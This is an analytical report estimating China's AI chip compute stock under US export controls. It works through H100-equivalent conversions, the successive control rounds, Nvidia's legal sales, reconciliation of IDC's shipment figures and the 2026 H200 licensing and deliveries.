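# Estimating China's AI compute stock under export controls

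## What is being counted, in what unit, and under which rules

China's AI compute stock is the total computing power of the specialised chips that Chinese organisations can use to train and run AI models. Most of the world's leading AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which of them may go to China. Chinese firms have since bought the chips that are still allowed, bought banned ones from smugglers, ordered from domestic designers such as Huawei, and rented capacity in data centres abroad.

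Nobody publishes a total for China's AI compute, and estimates differ widely because smugglers hide their trade and cloud companies do not disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) for chips in China and chips rented abroad together, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range is 9% to 24% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk gives as the cumulative output of the leading chip designers. Its width matters to the main users of the number, who are officials writing export controls and forecasters trying to work out how large a model Chinese developers can train.

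### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is one piece of processed silicon cut from a wafer, or the finished device that goes into a server, called a package. A 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the parts of a package. The compute die does the arithmetic. Beside it, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of silicon, holds the model's data and feeds it to the die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a package to do more arithmetic put several dies in it. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large compute dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's most capable chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also has two compute dies, so an analyst has to halve a count of compute dies to get a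 count of 910Cs.

A finished AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks and packaging, and the scarcest of these caps output. Suppose each device takes two dies and eight HBM stacks, and a manufacturer has 2 million working dies, 4 million working stacks and plenty of packaging capacity. It has enough dies for 1 million devices but enough memory for only 500,000. Packaging yield, the share of packages that work, lowers output further. If one package in ten fails, the manufacturer ships 450,000 devices and loses the good dies and memory in the rest. Epoch AI finds that HBM limits Huawei's output in 2026, so a count of Huawei's chips has to track memory supply as closely as die supply.

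### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Chips differ so much in strength that a bare number of units means little. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that began shipping in 2022. (Eight bits is the length of the numbers in the calculation; shorter numbers are less precise and faster to process.) The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion of these operations a second. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit the American rules, can perform about 296 trillion. The conversion is then

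296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15, and 1,000 H20s × 0.15 = 150 H100e.

An Ascend 910C comes out at about 0.77, so 1,000 of them make 770 H100e.

American export rules use a closely related measure, total processing performance (TPP). The agency that writes the rules is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

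TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula includes the 2 because datasheets count this as two operations. In practice, one can multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 16,000, and for the H20 it is about 2,370.

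TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of its numbers, so a chip doesn't look stronger just because its maker quotes a shorter number format. Huawei rates the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, at 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 8,000 either way, half that of an H100. BIS also requires the figure for dense calculations. Datasheets often print a "sparse" figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip over zeros, so comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure introduces an error of a factor of two.

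For Huawei chips, the conversion is partly guesswork. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the methods notes to Epoch AI's sales dataset, cites published ratings for versions of the older Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It reports no published 8-bit rating for the 910C and assumes that rating is about double the 16-bit one.

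H100e is also a measure of peak arithmetic, which real workloads never reach. Effective compute is what a workload obtains after losses to memory, networking, software and idle time. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to lose more than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is much less mature, so H100e probably overstates Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's. H100e understates the H20 when it is used to answer users. A model has to read its weights from memory again for each new word, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has very high memory bandwidth for its class, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at this work. Counting chips by memory bandwidth would reflect that advantage.

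### Whose chips, and at what date

"China's compute" has three meanings. It can mean the chips located in China, whoever owns them. It can mean the chips that Chinese firms own anywhere in the world, including those in clusters they have built in Southeast Asia. The widest meaning is all the chips that Chinese firms can use, including those they rent from foreign companies.

The choice of what to count changes the estimate more than most of the technical disputes do. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e includes about 460,000 of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips, for a total of about 1.8 million inside China. The remaining roughly one million is computing power that Chinese firms use remotely, for which ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The remote figure combines clusters that Chinese companies built abroad with capacity in American,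 European and other Asian data centres, so readers cannot work out from it how much Chinese firms own.

The law has also treated owning chips and using them differently. BIS (2026), in guidance dated 31 May, reminded exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, whatever the destination country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in a third country, and data centres multiplied in China's neighbours to serve that demand.

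Estimates also differ in whether they measure a stock, the chips held at a given date, or a flow, the chips added over a period. You and colleagues put the flow of Huawei chips at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Their sum, 710,000, is a fair estimate of the stock of Huawei chips at the end of 2025 only if earlier production was small, few chips have failed, and customers are running the chips Huawei shipped. The first condition probably holds, since You and colleagues think the vast majority of Ascends are less than two years old. The others are less certain. Chips can wait months between sale and installation, and ChinaTalk makes no deduction for chips that have burned out.

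Comparing a stock with a flow, or measuring against an old stock, quickly becomes misleading in a market growing this fast. Epoch AI's median estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is 23 million H100e, more than the 20 million total against which ChinaTalk measured China's share.

### The control rounds

A chip's legal status depends on when it crossed the border. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, could legally enter the country in the summer of 2023. By that December it needed a licence, so an H800 that arrived then without one should be counted as smuggled.

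BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the links and leaving the arithmetic speed almost unchanged, so it could go on selling. The 2023 rule dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the compute dies in square millimetres. This extended the controls to smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The H20 stayed under the new limits because its TPP of about 2,370 was just below 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 limit for a chip with that TPP.

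Later rounds of controls covered more than finished chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers components and factory tools, and Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), lists HBM among the items with new or revised entries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the terms for selling some chips to China, but ten months later BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the terms for renting them outside China. The threshold for renting comes from Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

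| Round | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | In force 21 October 2022 | Chips need a licence if they have a link speed of 600 GB/s or more and also score 4,800 or more (trillions of operations per second × bit length) |
| October 2023 | In force 17 November 2023 | Chips need a licence at a TPP of 4,800; at 2,400 if density is 1.6 or more; at 1,600 if density is 3.2 or more |
| December 2024 | Issued 2 December 2024 | Controls extend to HBM |
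| April 2025 | April 2025 | The H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 need a licence, and sales stop |
| Summer 2025 | July and August 2025 | Washington reopens H20 sales under licence; Beijing then discourages Chinese firms from buying |
| January 2026 | In force 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200 |
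| November 2026 | In force 19 November 2026 | Chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere, that gives firms based in China or other listed countries more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, about 750 H100s |

The table leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule. Some forecasts from early 2025 assume that the AI Diffusion Rule would take effect.

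### How an estimate gets a median and a 90% interval

Most inputs to these counts are ranges. An analyst may think that Huawei made around 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in a year, and that each performs between 1,500 and 1,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives two extremes, but doesn't show how likely either is. A Monte Carlo estimate addresses this through repeated sampling. The analyst gives each input a range and judges which values in it are more likely. A computer then picks a value for each input at random, according to those likelihoods, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times.

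For Huawei in 2025, one run might draw 590,000 910Cs at 1,520 trillion operations per second each (about 453,000 H100e) and 210,000 older 910Bs at 640 trillion each (about 68,000 H100e), for a total of 521,000 H100e. The computer repeats this with fresh draws many thousands of times (ChinaTalk used 200,000). The median is the middle total, and the 90% interval is the range left after cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. For 2025, the simulation by You and colleagues gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

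The interval expresses the analyst's uncertainty and is only as good as the ranges that went in. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 Ascends. Even if all of them were 910Cs, that would be about 154,000 H100e, far below the bottom of You and colleagues' interval. They had excluded the official figure because it disagreed with the other estimates and may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That seems reasonable, but they made the decision before running the simulation, so the 90% interval does not account for the possibility that it was wrong.

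Adding the low and high ends of several ranges doesn't usually give the right range for their total, though adding medians roughly works. ChinaTalk's range for the national total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, is almost exactly the sum of the low ends of its four source ranges (1.75 million) and the sum of the high ends (4.8 million). If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, all four will rarely be low together, and a simulation of the whole sum would produce a narrower range. The wide range is closer to right if the errors tend to go in the same direction, as they would if Chinese demand were undercounted generally. Some errors may instead partly cancel, because a firm that cannot smuggle chips has more reason to rent them, and one that can rent has less reason to smuggle.

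## Nvidia's legal sales to China from the A100 to the H20

Legally imported chips are the best-documented part of China's stock, because Nvidia and its rival AMD are listed companies and have to publish accounts. Neither company publishes how many chips it has sold in China, so analysts estimate its revenue from AI chips sold to Chinese customers and divide by an average price.

### From revenue to a number of chips

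The H20 is the simplest case because Nvidia designed it for China and sold it there only from February 2024 to April 2025. Most of those sales fell in Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025. Nvidia's revenue that year was $130.5 billion, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Customers with a billing address in China accounted for $17.1 billion, or about 13%, according to figures that Voronoi (2025), a data-visualisation site, took from Nvidia's accounts.

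The $17.1 billion can't go straight into the division, because it also covers gaming cards, networking equipment and other products. You and colleagues start instead from Nvidia's worldwide revenue from data-centre computing, $102.2 billion, and give the H20 a share of about 13%, in line with China's share of all revenue. For the next quarter they have a direct figure: Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025). The rest is arithmetic:

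$102.2 billion × 13% ≈ $13.3 billion

$13.3 billion + $4.6 billion = $17.9 billion

$17.9 billion ÷ $12,000 per chip ≈ 1.49 million chips

1.49 million × 0.15 ≈ 223,000 H100e

The 13% share is an assumption, but the quarter with the direct figure supports it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, which was 13.5% of its $34.2 billion computing revenue. Reuters also reported in February 2025 that analysts put 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million units, worth over $12 billion, which is close to the first line above. This is weaker support because the analysts may also have divided revenue by price.

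The price is less certain than the revenue. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and You et al. use a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. For the same revenue, the lowest prices in both ranges imply 1.8 million chips, or about 268,000 H100e, and the highest imply 1.2 million, or about 186,000. Nvidia's computing revenue also includes some software, rented capacity and complete servers, so part of it came from things other than chips.

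Outside China, this kind of estimate can be checked against Nvidia's own count. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model by You and colleagues gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low respectively. A 15% error in the H20 count would be about 33,000 H100e.

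### The tally for all legal chips

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to add up all legal sales to China from the A100 onwards. The A800 was the Chinese version of the older A100, and the H800 was the Chinese version of the H100. AMD's counterparts to the A100 and the H20 were the MI250X and the MI308X.

| Chip | Period of legal sale to China | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
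| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 197,789 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 0.32 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 0.15 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | Until April 2025 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,523 |
| Total | | about 1.97 million | | about 463,000 |

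ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. The figures are medians from a model, and their last few digits are not significant.

H20s make up three quarters of the units but slightly less than half of the computing power. The 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold in about a year, supply a quarter of the computing power. An error of 10,000 in the H800 count therefore changes the computing power estimate as much as an error of about 67,000 in the H20 count. You et al. price the H800 at $25,000 to $35,000, partly because Reuters reported that servers with eight of them sold for about $280,000.

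"Legal" here describes the sale, regardless of how the buyer used the chip. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports a policy group's claim that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this very likely breached separate US limits on chips for supercomputers. The tally still includes those H20s because Nvidia needed no licence when it sold them.

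The estimate of A100 sales to China is the least certain, mainly because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Every A800, H800 and H20 was meant for China, so an estimate of worldwide sales of those chips is also an estimate of Chinese purchases. For the A100, analysts have to estimate worldwide sales and then guess China's share. Even the worldwide figure is uncertain. For the first quarter of 2022, You and colleagues estimate 148,000 A100s worldwide, with a 90% interval of 113,000 to 191,000. Nvidia did not separate computing from networking in its data-centre revenue that year, so they had to estimate that split too.

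Epoch AI's Nvidia series also starts only in 2022, whereas the A100 first shipped in June 2020. ChinaTalk's count is meant to cover both years before the October 2022 controls, but it has less data for the first and may miss some sales. Retirements, which neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* deducts, could instead make the total too high. You et al. think a chip typically lasts three to six years, and A100s from 2020 have now reached the end of that range. If half of the A100s in the tally had gone out of service, the total would fall by about 31,000 H100e.

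ChinaTalk attributes the width of its interval mostly to the A100s, but they can't explain all of it. The low end is 68,000 H100e below the total, and the A100s add up to only 62,000. Prices must account for much of the rest. The range of H20 prices alone lowers the total by about 37,000 H100e or raises it by about 45,000. The A100 count is the least certain in proportion to its size, but a better estimate of the H20 price would probably do more to narrow the interval.

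### The MI308X

ChinaTalk's AMD line appears to contain a conversion error. It counts 32,500 MI308Xs as 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 each, which would give the chip a TPP of about 10,500. That is more than twice the licence threshold of 4,800 (0.30 of an H100) that has applied since November 2023, yet the controls did not reach the MI308 until April 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

You and colleagues describe the MI308X as a version of AMD's full-strength MI300X adapted to meet the export rules. The most likely explanation for the conversion error is that someone gave the MI308X the MI300X's speed rating. At the legal ceiling of 0.30 H100e per chip, the 32,500 chips would equal at most about 9,800 H100e, and at the H20's 0.15 they would equal about 4,900. The number of units is also doubtful, because You and colleagues say it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the chip in volume. Correcting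 the conversion lowers the total from about 463,000 H100e to between 446,000 and 451,000, a small change compared with the interval.

### Reading Nvidia's filings

Until mid-2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the place where it billed the customer. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. For fiscal year 2025, this raised its reported revenue from China from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, or from 13% to 19% of the company's total. Applying the 19% share instead of 13% to computing revenue would raise the estimate of H20 sales for that year from $13.3 billion to $19.6 billion, and the number of chips from about 1.1 million to 1.6 million.

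Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China is a poor guide to the number of AI chips inside the country. It includes sales to Chinese server makers whose machines go abroad and to Chinese internet companies that buy equipment for foreign data centres. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may both differ from the headquarters location. The total also includes many products other than AI chips. In fiscal year 2026, which ran from late January 2025 to late January 2026, this revenue was $19.7 billion, of which H20 sales to China made up only about $4.7 billion. Dividing the full $19.7 billion by the price of an H20 would give about 1.7 million chips, roughly four times the number implied by H20 sales.

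Customers with Singapore billing addresses accounted for $23.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2025. This is far more than the city-state could use, so much of it could be mistaken for hidden sales to China. Nvidia says that companies use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there. Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore billings were $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue among them. The other 1% can't have been more than about $100 million. These figures cover only the companies that paid Nvidia, so they can't rule out later resale to smugglers, but they are not a reason to add Singapore revenue to the legal count.

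On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20 chips to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would stay in place indefinitely. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but eventually took one of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. The charge covered H20 inventory that Nvidia no longer expected to sell and parts that it had promised to buy, all of which stayed out of China.

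The second sum is $2.5 billion of H20 revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported missing that quarter because it could not ship the chips. Counting this as sales would add about 220,000 chips, or 33,000 H100e, that were never delivered. The charge and the missed revenue probably overlap, since chips ready for those orders would have become surplus inventory. Counting both as sales would therefore probably include some undelivered chips twice.

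Nvidia sold some of the surplus H20s outside China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, an article by a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025 but sold about $650 million of them to unrestricted customers in other countries. At 2025 prices that is about 57,000 chips. An H20 sale therefore no longer proves that the buyer was Chinese, as it did when the chip first came out. In August 2025 Washington granted licences for some Chinese customers, and Nvidia made about $60 million from them, equivalent to roughly 5,000 chips, or less than 800 H100e.

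After that, legal sales of Nvidia's data-centre chips to China nearly stopped. Nvidia said in its annual report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from that market by January 2026. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, it assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the following quarter, although the US government had by then begun to license the more powerful H200.

### Buying ahead of the controls

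Chinese companies had good reason to buy early, because each chip was legally available for only a short time. Nvidia's first restricted chips were the A100 and H100, which needed a licence from August 2022, two months before the US published its rule. Nvidia replaced them with the A800 and H800, which it sold until a new rule ended their sale in October 2023. You et al. estimate that these two chips together made up about 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue until then. Nvidia had no equivalent for China until the H20 began shipping in February 2024, so a company that wanted H800s for a training run in 2024 had to receive them in 2023. The sales figures don't show how much of the buying in 2023 was stockpiling and how much was part of the general rush for AI chips that year.

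The evidence for early 2025 is better because Nvidia disclosed both what it shipped and what it could not. Shipments alone were 13.5% of computing revenue, in line with the year before. Adding the $2.5 billion of unshipped H20s brings demand for the quarter to $7.1 billion, or about 19% of computing revenue with those chips included. That is more than double the average of $3.3 billion a quarter in fiscal year 2025. Buyers placed these orders before the licence requirement became public, which fits a rush to stock up but also a real increase in the need for chips to run AI models. Nvidia's accounts don't show why they bought.

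Buying chips early moves purchases from one year to another, and it increases the later stock only if a ban would have blocked the later purchases. Suppose a company plans to buy 10,000 H20s in 2024 and 10,000 in 2025, but buys all 20,000 in 2024 because it fears a ban. The flow for 2024 doubles and the flow for 2025 drops to zero. If no ban arrives, the company has 20,000 H20s at the end of 2025 under either plan, and only the stock at the end of 2024 differs. If a ban arrives in January 2025, the company has 20,000 H20s instead of the 10,000 it would have had without stockpiling.

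The published series can also misdate sales, because Nvidia's quarters don't match calendar quarters and Epoch AI spreads each quarter's sales evenly across its days. For the quarter from 27 January to 27 April 2025, this places about 30% of the $4.6 billion in H20 sales after 1 April, although the licence requirement came on 9 April. Probably about half of the chips dated after 1 April belong in the first calendar quarter. Moving them would change the quarterly flows but not the total of 1.5 million.

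### IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards

The market research company IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards among the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to data reviewed by Reuters and reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). This figure is the hardest to reconcile with the sales described above, because Nvidia's H20 sales stopped in April. The $4.6 billion of H20 sales from late January until then represents about 400,000 chips, and the first weeks of January add perhaps 100,000. That makes about 500,000 H20s for the year and leaves about 1.7 million of IDC's Nvidia cards unexplained.

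Smuggled chips could account for only some of them. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 312,000 H100e into China in 2025, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. Even if they were all H100s, the high end would be 565,000 cards, a third of the gap. Many were probably Blackwell-generation B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, so the number of cards would be smaller. A count of vendors' shipments also may well not include smuggled cards.

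Distributors' stock could explain another part of the gap. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, often a server maker or distributor, and the finished server may reach its user months later. Some H20s sold in 2024 could therefore appear in IDC's figures for 2025. But Nvidia has sold only about 1.5 million H20s to China in total, so a gap of 700,000 would remain even if all of them had reached users in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips must have gone into use before then, given how much Chinese firms wanted them.

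Nvidia's revenue suggests that the cards sold for less than $11,400 on average. At that price, 2.2 million H20s would have cost about $25 billion, more than the $19.7 billion that Nvidia received from all Chinese-headquartered customers for all products in almost exactly the same twelve months. Subtracting the H20 sales leaves about $15 billion, or at most about $8,800 for each of 1.7 million cards. The average price must have been well below that, because the same money also paid for networking equipment, gaming cards for personal computers and goods that Chinese companies used abroad. The limit isn't strict, because foreign server makers also sell machines in China. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies came from end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves open where the rest went.

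Fortune reported that customers with a billing address in China paid Nvidia $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, when it was selling no H20s there. Some of that was probably for cards weak enough to need no licence, which a customer could put into a server for AI work. You et al. deliberately exclude gaming cards and round sales of minor data-centre cards to zero. These include the L40, a lower-grade card from 2023 that one analyst had expected to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion that year. IDC also seems to use a broader definition for AMD, since its figure of 160,000 cards in one year is five times the number of MI308Xs that ChinaTalk counts for all years. But IDC's count of 812,000 Huawei chips is close to the 800,000 that You et al. estimate for Huawei's main models alone, so IDC doesn't seem to include large numbers of minor cards for every company.

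The best explanation is that most of the unexplained cards were lower-end Nvidia products, and that a smaller part came from distributors' stock and smuggling. This is an inference from prices, because IDC's published figures don't break the 2.2 million down by model. Multiplying the full 2.2 million by the H20's 0.15 and adding the result to the stock would be a mistake.

Leaving out the cheaper cards altogether may also be a mistake. If none of the 1.7 million cards had already been counted and each was as fast as an H20, they would add about 255,000 H100e and push the legal total well above 570,000, the top of ChinaTalk's interval. At a quarter of the H20's speed, they would add about 64,000, and the total would stay within the interval. The lower figure seems more likely, given how little the cards can have cost.

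## The H200 licences of 2026: chips approved, sold and delivered

Nvidia sold almost no data-centre chips to China in the last months of 2025. The trade restarted in 2026 with the H200, a much stronger chip that matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. One H200 therefore counts as 1.0 H100e, and 100,000 of them add as much computing power as about 670,000 H20s. The H200 is harder to count because each chip needed permission from both Washington and Beijing. By November 2026, the number of chips Washington had approved, the number Nvidia had sold and the number that had entered mainland China differed widely. Nobody has published a figure for the chips running in data centres.

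### The terms of the January rule

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Under the January 2026 rule that carried this out, BIS reviews applications case by case. An exporter qualifies only if its shipments of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, do not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. For a single product, this means at most half as many chips. The exporter also has to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

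A laboratory headquartered in the United States must test, on American soil, a sample from every shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each licensed chip has to pass through the United States on its way to China, and the government collects the 25% tariff there. The tariff comes from a separate action under Section 232, an American law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds, and not from the BIS rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. The testing requirement should also give BIS a good record of licensed shipments, because the exporter must send it the laboratory's certificate before any chips leave.

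The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a chip would come from a third country, or when the buyer is a Chinese company operating elsewhere. A Chinese firm therefore has some chance of getting a licence for H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen, but would probably be refused one for a data centre in Malaysia.

### How many chips the cap allowed

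The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used past sales to estimate the cap at between 787,000 and 1 million H200s in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated about 890,000 in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. It assumed that combined American sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X were a little under two million in the previous year. This doesn't quite match the rule, which counts each product separately and from its launch, but the result falls in the middle of IFP's range.

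The cap had little room to grow after January. By IFP's count, sales of H100s and H200s peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to newer chips. The condition on American supply could have set a lower limit than the cap. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock to China would deprive American customers, but strong evidence that making new H200s would, because they compete with newer chips for scarce memory and factory capacity. If BIS had read the condition as IFP did, it might have approved only the 700,000 already in stock.

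Selling the full cap of 890,000 H200s would have added 890,000 H100e, about half of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. IAPS puts the increase at over 250% of China's projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline below about 360,000 H100e, which must leave out most of the chips China already had. Some forecasts for 2026 assumed sales on roughly this scale.

### From licence to delivery

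Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, at least twice what the cap allowed. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Nvidia planned to start shipments with 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock. Beijing had not approved any purchases at that point. In early March Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Chinese import approvals, and gave the factory capacity to its next generation of chips. Later that month it said it would resume production.

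Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so the approvals covered at most about 1 million chips. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told a congressional committee that "very few" of them had been shipped. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he was speaking of mainland China and Hong Kong together. Kessler had a political reason to play down the sales, since many in Congress disliked them, but Nvidia's figures support him. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put H200 sales to customers based in China at less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter to late July. That is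 under $890 million, or fewer than 33,000 chips at the $27,000 price IFP reports for Chinese buyers.

The main obstacle was Beijing, which did not want its technology companies to depend more on American chips. Officials considered making firms buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could make limited purchases for training models, but that they wanted firms to favour Chinese processors for running models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. By August the first H200s were entering under individual import licences, and James reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

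Several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If "several" means three to seven, they received 30,000 to 70,000 chips in total. Even if all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 each, the total would be only 100,000. The figure of 10,000 comes from one anonymous source and could easily be wrong, but mainland prices also suggest that the number delivered was small. At the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, four times the reported price of a licensed one, though the server price also covers other parts. Sellers could hardly have asked so much if licensed chips had been arriving by the hundred thousand.

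Chinese firms also turned to weaker cards. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card stays below the general licence threshold of 4,800 TPP, the whole order equals at most about 900,000 H100e, and probably much less. If Nvidia delivered it, the order would still matter to the national total, but orders are a poor guide to deliveries, as they were for the two million H200s ordered in January.

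### $2.4 billion of sales and 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. She added that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the announcement came a day after Washington moved to restrict Chinese firms' remote access to chips abroad, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

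The sales figure converts into chips as follows:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 per chip ≈ 89,000 chips ≈ 89,000 H100e

American online sellers charge $30,000 to $34,000 for an H200, and at those prices the result is 71,000 to 80,000 chips. The $27,000 price could also be too high, because it may include a 25% duty that Nvidia passes on and leaves out of its revenue. In that case Nvidia receives $21,600 per chip, and the result is 111,000.

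A larger uncertainty is which chips Nvidia sold. Financial Express (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, and the H20 is also a Hopper chip. If China had spent all the money on H20s at $12,000 each, it would have bought 200,000 chips, or only 30,000 H100e. This is unlikely, because Nvidia specified the H200 when it described the previous quarter's licensed sales, and Chinese buyers had good reason to prefer the H200.

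According to the CNA report that gave the 10,000 figure, about 600,000 H200s were also in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's sales. Nvidia's licensed sales for that quarter and the previous one totaled at most $3.3 billion, or about 122,000 chips at that price. A lower price can't explain the difference, because 600,000 chips would have to sell for $5,500 each to total $3.3 billion.

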